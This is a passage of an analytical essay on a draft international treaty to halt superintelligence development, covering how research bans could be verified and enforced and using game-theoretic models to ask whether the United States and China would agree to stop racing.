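The draft restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training it outside monitored sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and better chip designs. The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under supervision, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, publish or teach. Work on particular uses such as drug discovery or climate models would stay legal as long as it didn't advance AI in general. These research restrictions are the part of the treaty closest to Joy's original idea of relinquishment.

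*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 mechanisms for checking such a ban, grouped into four families. Five of the mechanisms, such as teaching researchers the rules, are ways to prevent violations rather than check for them.

| Family | What it would detect | Cost to privacy and secrets | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects (8 mechanisms) | Secret laboratories and data centres | Small for whistleblowers, large for searches and interception | Mostly, though lie detectors are unreliable |
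| Monitoring declared organisations (12) | Forbidden work at known companies and universities | Inspectors might see code, plans and what employees do all day | Audits and record-keeping are, but automated code review is not |
| Checking declared chips (5) | Forbidden experiments, new training methods, and AI systems doing research | Software would read users' conversations and developers' code | Mostly not |
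| Preventing spread (3) | Very little directly, since the aim is to keep capable models, algorithms and data from violators | Less open publication | Partly, but company security probably can't stop a determined state |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowing also intrudes least on privacy, because it doesn't require watching people who have done nothing wrong. He suggests rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would add asylum for informants and their families. Pasechnik had to leave his country to expose the Soviet germ-warfare programme. Asylum would have helped someone in his position come forward sooner.

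Interviews are a weaker check because the draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee them. Inspectors could question people who used to do research that is now illegal. Government oversight protects these people from foreign intimidation, but it also means that a Chinese scientist might have to accuse the Chinese government in front of one of its officials.

For companies that have declared themselves, Scher prefers software to human inspectors. A program could read all of a company's code and report only whether it had found a forbidden training method. That would protect trade secrets better than anything Joy suggested. But inspectors would need proof that the program had examined all the code, and nobody has yet shown that such a system works against a company that tries to fool it.

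Monitoring chips would also help enforce the research ban. Anyone training a model on a monitored cluster would have to submit the code, and inspectors would compare it with the methods known before the treaty. A secret group might find a better algorithm using a few chips, but it couldn't use that algorithm at a large declared site without revealing that somebody had broken the ban. The check would fail only if the group also had a large secret site, which is why Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

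Monitoring inference raises the worst privacy problem. If an AI system can do research, inspectors need to know that nobody is using it for forbidden research, so a program has to examine what people type and what the system replies. To use invented numbers, if there were a billion such exchanges a day and the program wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a day. Many would involve private conversations, and human inspectors couldn't read them all.

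The draft would leave existing AI models running. A secret project could then rely on AI systems instead of human researchers, and would employ far fewer people who might report it. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing systems were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is already dated, since Amodei wrote only a year later that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. Detection through insiders, the best method, becomes weaker as AI becomes more capable, which is a good reason to build the other methods early.

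### Inspections and the response to violations

Inspectors would be at the declared sites continuously. The draft also allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, who could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

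A serious flaw in this system is that either of the two countries most able to cheat, the United States and China, could veto an inspection of itself. They are the first members of the Executive Council, which must approve a challenge inspection unanimously. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country has no right of refusal, though according to Scher's catalogue no country has ever used the challenge procedure. The draft partly makes up for the veto by barring interference with either side's satellites and other intelligence gathering. A refusal would also look very suspicious, but it would leave unresolved the suspicions that inspections were supposed to settle.

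When one country suspects another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any member can take them if there is credible evidence that somebody is about to build a superintelligence, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

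Under the draft, such attacks must be proportionate, spare civilians where practical, and stop once the threat has ended. The attacker must publish its reasons and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The Executive Council then reviews the attack, but its decisions generally require unanimity, so it probably couldn't condemn an American strike without an American vote. The threat of attack would be fairly credible against a small country with one secret data centre, but much less so against the United States or China, because bombing a nuclear power might start the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

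Countries could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but they would first have to surrender or disable their large clusters and the machines that make advanced chips. Any country that kept this equipment would remain subject to attack. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bombs despite sanctions. They warn that earlier treaties show only that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures will work for AI.

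### Can anyone define the forbidden research?

McGinnis doubted that scientists could tell which discoveries would advance AI. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, similarly doubts that a statute can easily define the point at which a machine resembles a human mind.

The transformer is a good test of the draft. Its inventors presented it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Translation is a specific application, which the draft would encourage, but the transformer also greatly reduced the computing needed to train general AI, and the draft would forbid research that does this. A reviewer reading the research plan beforehand would probably have approved it.

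Scher and colleagues address this with a list of approved methods. Above 10²² FLOP, a developer could use only techniques on the list, so inspectors would only have to recognise that a technique was new, not decide whether it was dangerous. This works well for large training runs but much less well for small experiments and mathematics on paper, where there is no list and the technical body would have to rule on borderline cases one at a time. The 2026 American policy on dangerous biology has the same difficulty. Scher's catalogue avoids the problem by leaving the definition to others, although several of its mechanisms can't work without one.

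### Secret work, foreign work and scattered computers

Chesterman also warns, much as Kurzweil warned Joy, that prohibition may drive AI development underground or offshore. But he adds that some red lines do exist, such as those against human cloning and biological weapons. These examples are only moderately encouraging, since cloning offers little profit and the Soviet Union ignored the biological weapons ban for nearly two decades.

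The best reply is that AI researchers in hiding can't rent a large data centre. If they move to a country outside the treaty, members would refuse to sell that country AI chips or the equipment to make them. The reply is weaker for research that needs only a few chips. A secret group could develop better algorithms for years without building anything dangerous. If the treaty then collapsed, the group's government would need much less computing to reach a superintelligence than anyone expected, so the halt would have gained time but made its own end more dangerous.

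Another objection is that developers might train a model on many small clusters in different places. The draft counts chips in different buildings as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work together on a task, and it bans research into training methods that would make monitored sites unnecessary. A project spread over many places also needs more staff, purchases and network traffic, any of which might reveal it. This is reassuring while training a leading model takes hundreds of thousands of chips, but it becomes less so as algorithms improve, so the reply depends on whether the research ban is obeyed.

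### The power of the inspectors

The treaty would give officials lists of researchers, the authority to shut down data centres, and access to companies' training data, which may include medical records. Many of these tools would be useful to a government that already monitors its critics, and Scher's catalogue warns that bad actors could use some of the mechanisms it lists for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

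Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people might end up with unrivalled military and economic power. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as multinational control, narrow powers and openness about how officials use them.

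This reply is convincing only to people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If Yann LeCun is right that language models can't lead to superintelligence, the treaty would create the surveillance without preventing anything. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people, because far more people work on AI than on hydrogen bombs.

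The draft's safeguards are weakest against abuse by the Executive Council, which can amend the treaty by agreement among its own members. Other countries can only make recommendations. Two governments, one of them authoritarian, could therefore widen the list of research forbidden worldwide. A larger council would make that abuse harder, but under the draft's rules each new member could also veto inspections.

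## Would rival countries agree to stop? The arms-race objection, 2010–2026

Even a treaty with perfect inspections would achieve little unless the United States and China both signed it. According to the arms-race objection, they never will, even if both would rather halt together than race. If China halts, the United States can win by continuing, and if China continues, the United States has to continue to avoid losing. The United States therefore continues in either case, China reasons the same way, and both end up in a race that neither wanted. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, between governments instead of companies. The objection is hard to dismiss because both governments could fully understand the danger and still race.

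### Who makes the objection

McGinnis argued in 2010 that no country would unilaterally give up the military advantage of computing. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, has made a more recent version of the argument. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote him as writing that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". AEI published his article on 27 October 2025, according to Ground News' *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025). Five days earlier, Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) had reported the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition.

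Pethokoukis pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues say that Wu announced it shortly after the call for a prohibition, but he did so before the call. He gave the speech in September, and NBC News had covered Alibaba's plans by 4 October, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). Wu was therefore not taking advantage of an American campaign to stop.

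His speech is evidence that a large Chinese company wants a superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about China as a whole. Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. The editor who introduced the column suspected that the speech had more to do with Alibaba's share price than with conviction. Alibaba planned to spread the $53 billion over three years, whereas Brookings points out that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, or about nine times as much per company per year.

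The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, made the same objection to Sanders and Casar's bill, saying that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks (ITIF, 2026). This is a fair criticism of a ban in one country, but it doesn't apply to a treaty that binds both the United States and China.

*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up. During the Cold War, the United States could close a gap in missiles by building more of them. But in an intelligence explosion the leader would improve faster than its rival, so the gap would keep growing.

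Brose sells AI-driven weapons, so he has a financial interest in the race, but his argument is serious. It also implies that racing is more dangerous, because the lead becomes permanent only if AI systems improve themselves very quickly, which is when people are most likely to lose control of them.

### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers shows when the objection holds. Suppose that a country developing a superintelligence gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not, and that p is the probability of losing control. If its rival abstains, the country can expect

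(1 − p) × W − p × D.

Abstaining as well would give it zero, so developing is the better choice only if p is below W/(W + D). If W is 10 and D is 90, p must be below 10 percent.

Now suppose the rival develops a superintelligence. Abstaining no longer removes the danger, because the rival's machine could destroy both countries. Suppose also that a country loses 10 if its rival succeeds safely, and that a race between two equal developers makes them careless, which raises the risk by a quarter.

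| Chance that a lone developer loses control | Both halt | Continue alone | Halt alone | Both race | What serves a country best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +5 | −14 | −5.6 | Continuing, whatever the rival does |
| 12% | 0 | −2 | −19.6 | −13.5 | Doing the same as the rival |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −22.5 | Doing the same as the rival |
| 40% | 0 | −30 | −42 | −45 | Halting, whatever the rival does |

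The 5 percent row is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement there would collapse unless somebody could punish cheats.

When the risk is between 10 percent and about 31 percent, the game has two stable outcomes. Either both countries halt or both race, and neither gains by changing course alone. A country's choice then depends on what it expects its rival to do. At a risk of 20 percent, it does better to halt if it sees at least a 26 percent chance that its rival will too. At 12 percent, it would need to be about 75 percent confident. Verification is therefore most valuable when the danger is only moderately above the 10 percent limit, because a government that sees a greater danger will accept much weaker evidence that its rival has halted.

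This is why Scher and colleagues built their draft treaty around inspections instead of trust. But a treaty must also get the two countries to stop in the first place. They are racing now, which is also a stable outcome, and neither has a reason to stop until it expects the other to, so they would have to stop at about the same time.

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, thinks the risk is so high that the dilemma disappears. He wrote in Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. If he is right about the danger, both governments belong in the bottom row and should stop even without a treaty. Neither has stopped, so either they don't believe him or they are acting against their own interests. Miotti admits that Washington has little interest in international cooperation.

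### When a halt serves a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a more elaborate model. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a halt since 2023.

The players are two countries, a leader and a follower, and each either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 minus the "winner's advantage", so it is worth nothing if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe harms both countries by C, measured against the value of a safe win. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but makes the country less likely to win.

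The 15 percent is Roussel and colleagues' own judgement, based loosely on surveys. In the largest survey, of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Roussel and colleagues call their figure an evidence-based estimate, but a survey of opinions can't measure how often people would lose control of a machine that nobody has built.

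Take two equal countries and a winner who takes everything. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. By the paper's formulas, a country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 percent. Racing and pausing are then equally good when

0.5 = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which gives C ≈ 1.6.

If a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning the race is good, neither country gains by abandoning a mutual pause. The same method gives a second threshold, above which a country should pause even while its rival races.

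| Conditions, with two equal countries | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing alone pays if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, and a small gain in speed matters a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but chance has more influence on who wins | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, and a small gain in speed matters a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race because C is too low. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the middle rows of the first example. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees no other chance of winning.

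In the model, a country that "pauses" develops superintelligence carefully rather than halting development, as campaigners want. One of the two countries always ends up with a superintelligence, even when both pause, and the model assumes that the machine is then perfectly safe. The thresholds therefore don't show that either country should stop today, although they look easy to pass because human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning a technological race is good.

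The result changes if a halt means that nobody builds the machine. Suppose that a halt is worth 0.5 to each country and that a country developing alone is certain to get there first. That country can expect 0.85 − 0.15C, so cheating is better than halting unless C is above about 2.3. This threshold is higher than the earlier 1.6, but the main conclusion still holds, since a mutual halt can serve both countries. Stopping alone, however, could now make sense only if a second racer made the race more dangerous, as in the first example. Otherwise, a country that halts while its rival races loses the race and still faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. By racing too, it would face the same risk with an even chance of winning, so it should race however terrible the catastrophe would be.

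The paper is therefore a good answer to the claim that a moratorium must be against a country's interests. It gives much less support for a country stopping first, so Pethokoukis's objection to a unilateral moratorium mostly holds.

The model also has only one round, as its authors acknowledge, so it leaves out the useful intermediate machines that Vinge expected to keep rivals going. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while other countries were already using AI to attack government websites.

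### Do governments reason this way?

Both models assume that the two governments agree about the risk. Suppose China's leaders put the risk at 5 percent and America's at 20 percent. In the first example, China would continue whatever happened. Knowing this, the United States would race as well, since −22.5 is better than −26, even though it believed the race had a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start a race, and that government might be the one that knows least about AI.

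A leader may also care less about a catastrophe than the country does, particularly if it would probably happen after the next election. If the leader counts D at half its value, the limit for developing alone rises from 10 percent to 18 percent (10/55). Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out the American election cycle, in which a party fighting for power may prefer a policy that harms the country in the long run.

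Companies have an even stronger reason to take risks, because they can't lose more than they own. A company that stands to gain 10 and can lose at most 10 would take any gamble with better than even odds. When a company says the country would lose too much by stopping, it may only mean that the company would. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies used fear of China to resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies.

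But not all companies want to race. New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that a freeze would suit the companies already in front. David Bellamy, a scientist at an institute in the United Arab Emirates whose model is about six months behind the best, said that whoever had the strongest model on the day of a freeze would dominate the market. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. A law or treaty would deal with the legal problem better than a private agreement, but it would leave the same companies in front.

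How much a country would gain by winning the race is also uncertain. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives anyone a decisive lead. Elgan (2026), in *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*, adds that American advances reach China quickly anyway, through open models, theft and "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. If leads are this brief, a country gains less by winning, and a mutual halt is easier to keep. The nuclear precedent gives this view some support. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, and that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been. But the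 precedent doesn't settle Brose's argument, because an atomic bomb couldn't help design a better one, as an AI system might.

The size of the United States' lead is also unclear, because it depends on what is measured. The Cipher Brief puts China's best models two to three months behind. But the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what leading means and why people treat models as decisive when manufacturing, energy and engineering talent also matter.

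Better information about the gap between rivals could make a race more dangerous. According to Roussel and colleagues, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in an earlier model that developers who know too much about a rival's progress are more likely to skimp on safety. Inspectors should therefore confirm that a country is obeying the limits without revealing how good its models are. Scher's proposed code-reading software would be well suited to this task.

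### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials mostly talk as if continuing were always best, as in the top row of the first example. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan made dominance in a global race its main goal. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* reports that Vice President Vance worried a pause might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly in military AI "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did compare the two risks, but he gave no estimate of either.

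Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that by September 2026 President Trump was calling AI's risks to humanity a "hoax" and supporters of a slowdown "treasonists". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose the race to China if it regulated hastily. The Democratic leaders in Congress called for urgent action, and eight in ten Americans polled supported regulation even if it slowed innovation. But regulation is a much milder demand than a halt, and people who support it may not want a halt.

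These statements weaken Roussel and colleagues' claim that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. The researchers cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, that year's 28-country Bletchley summit and the new national safety institutes. Trump cancelled Biden's order soon after taking office. Public worry has probably grown, but the American government moved in the opposite direction.

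Chinese officials have been more willing to discuss the danger. China's standards agency, working with its internet regulator, says AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily, a state newspaper, wrote that the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. President Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI while promoting China as a leader in open-source models. Those aims would be hard to reconcile if the framework included a halt, because nobody can recall a model after its developer releases it.

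None of these statements offers to limit China's own development, and Beijing distrusts the Americans who ask it to. In his September essay, Amodei proposed a slowdown and asked that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China Daily compared the American companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

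The Chinese complaint has some merit, because under Amodei's plan China would slow down while it was behind, and the chip controls would help to keep it there. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent, the leader loses almost nothing by pausing. But the harm a catastrophe must threaten before the follower would also pause rises from 1.6 to 3.7, because a pause would leave the follower almost certain to lose. Chip controls therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down but give China less reason to join it. The controls might still be worth having, because they also limit what China can build if it refuses to slow down.

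Some American supporters of competition with China want a mutual slowdown. Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar at AEI, where Pethokoukis also works, argues in the institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that if the United States is considering a pause, it needs to get serious about ensuring that China holds back too. But in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, Pethokoukis treated a deal between the two countries to delay superintelligence as an absurd premise, even for a work of speculation. Two months later the two governments set up their AI dialogue, with the next session scheduled for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).
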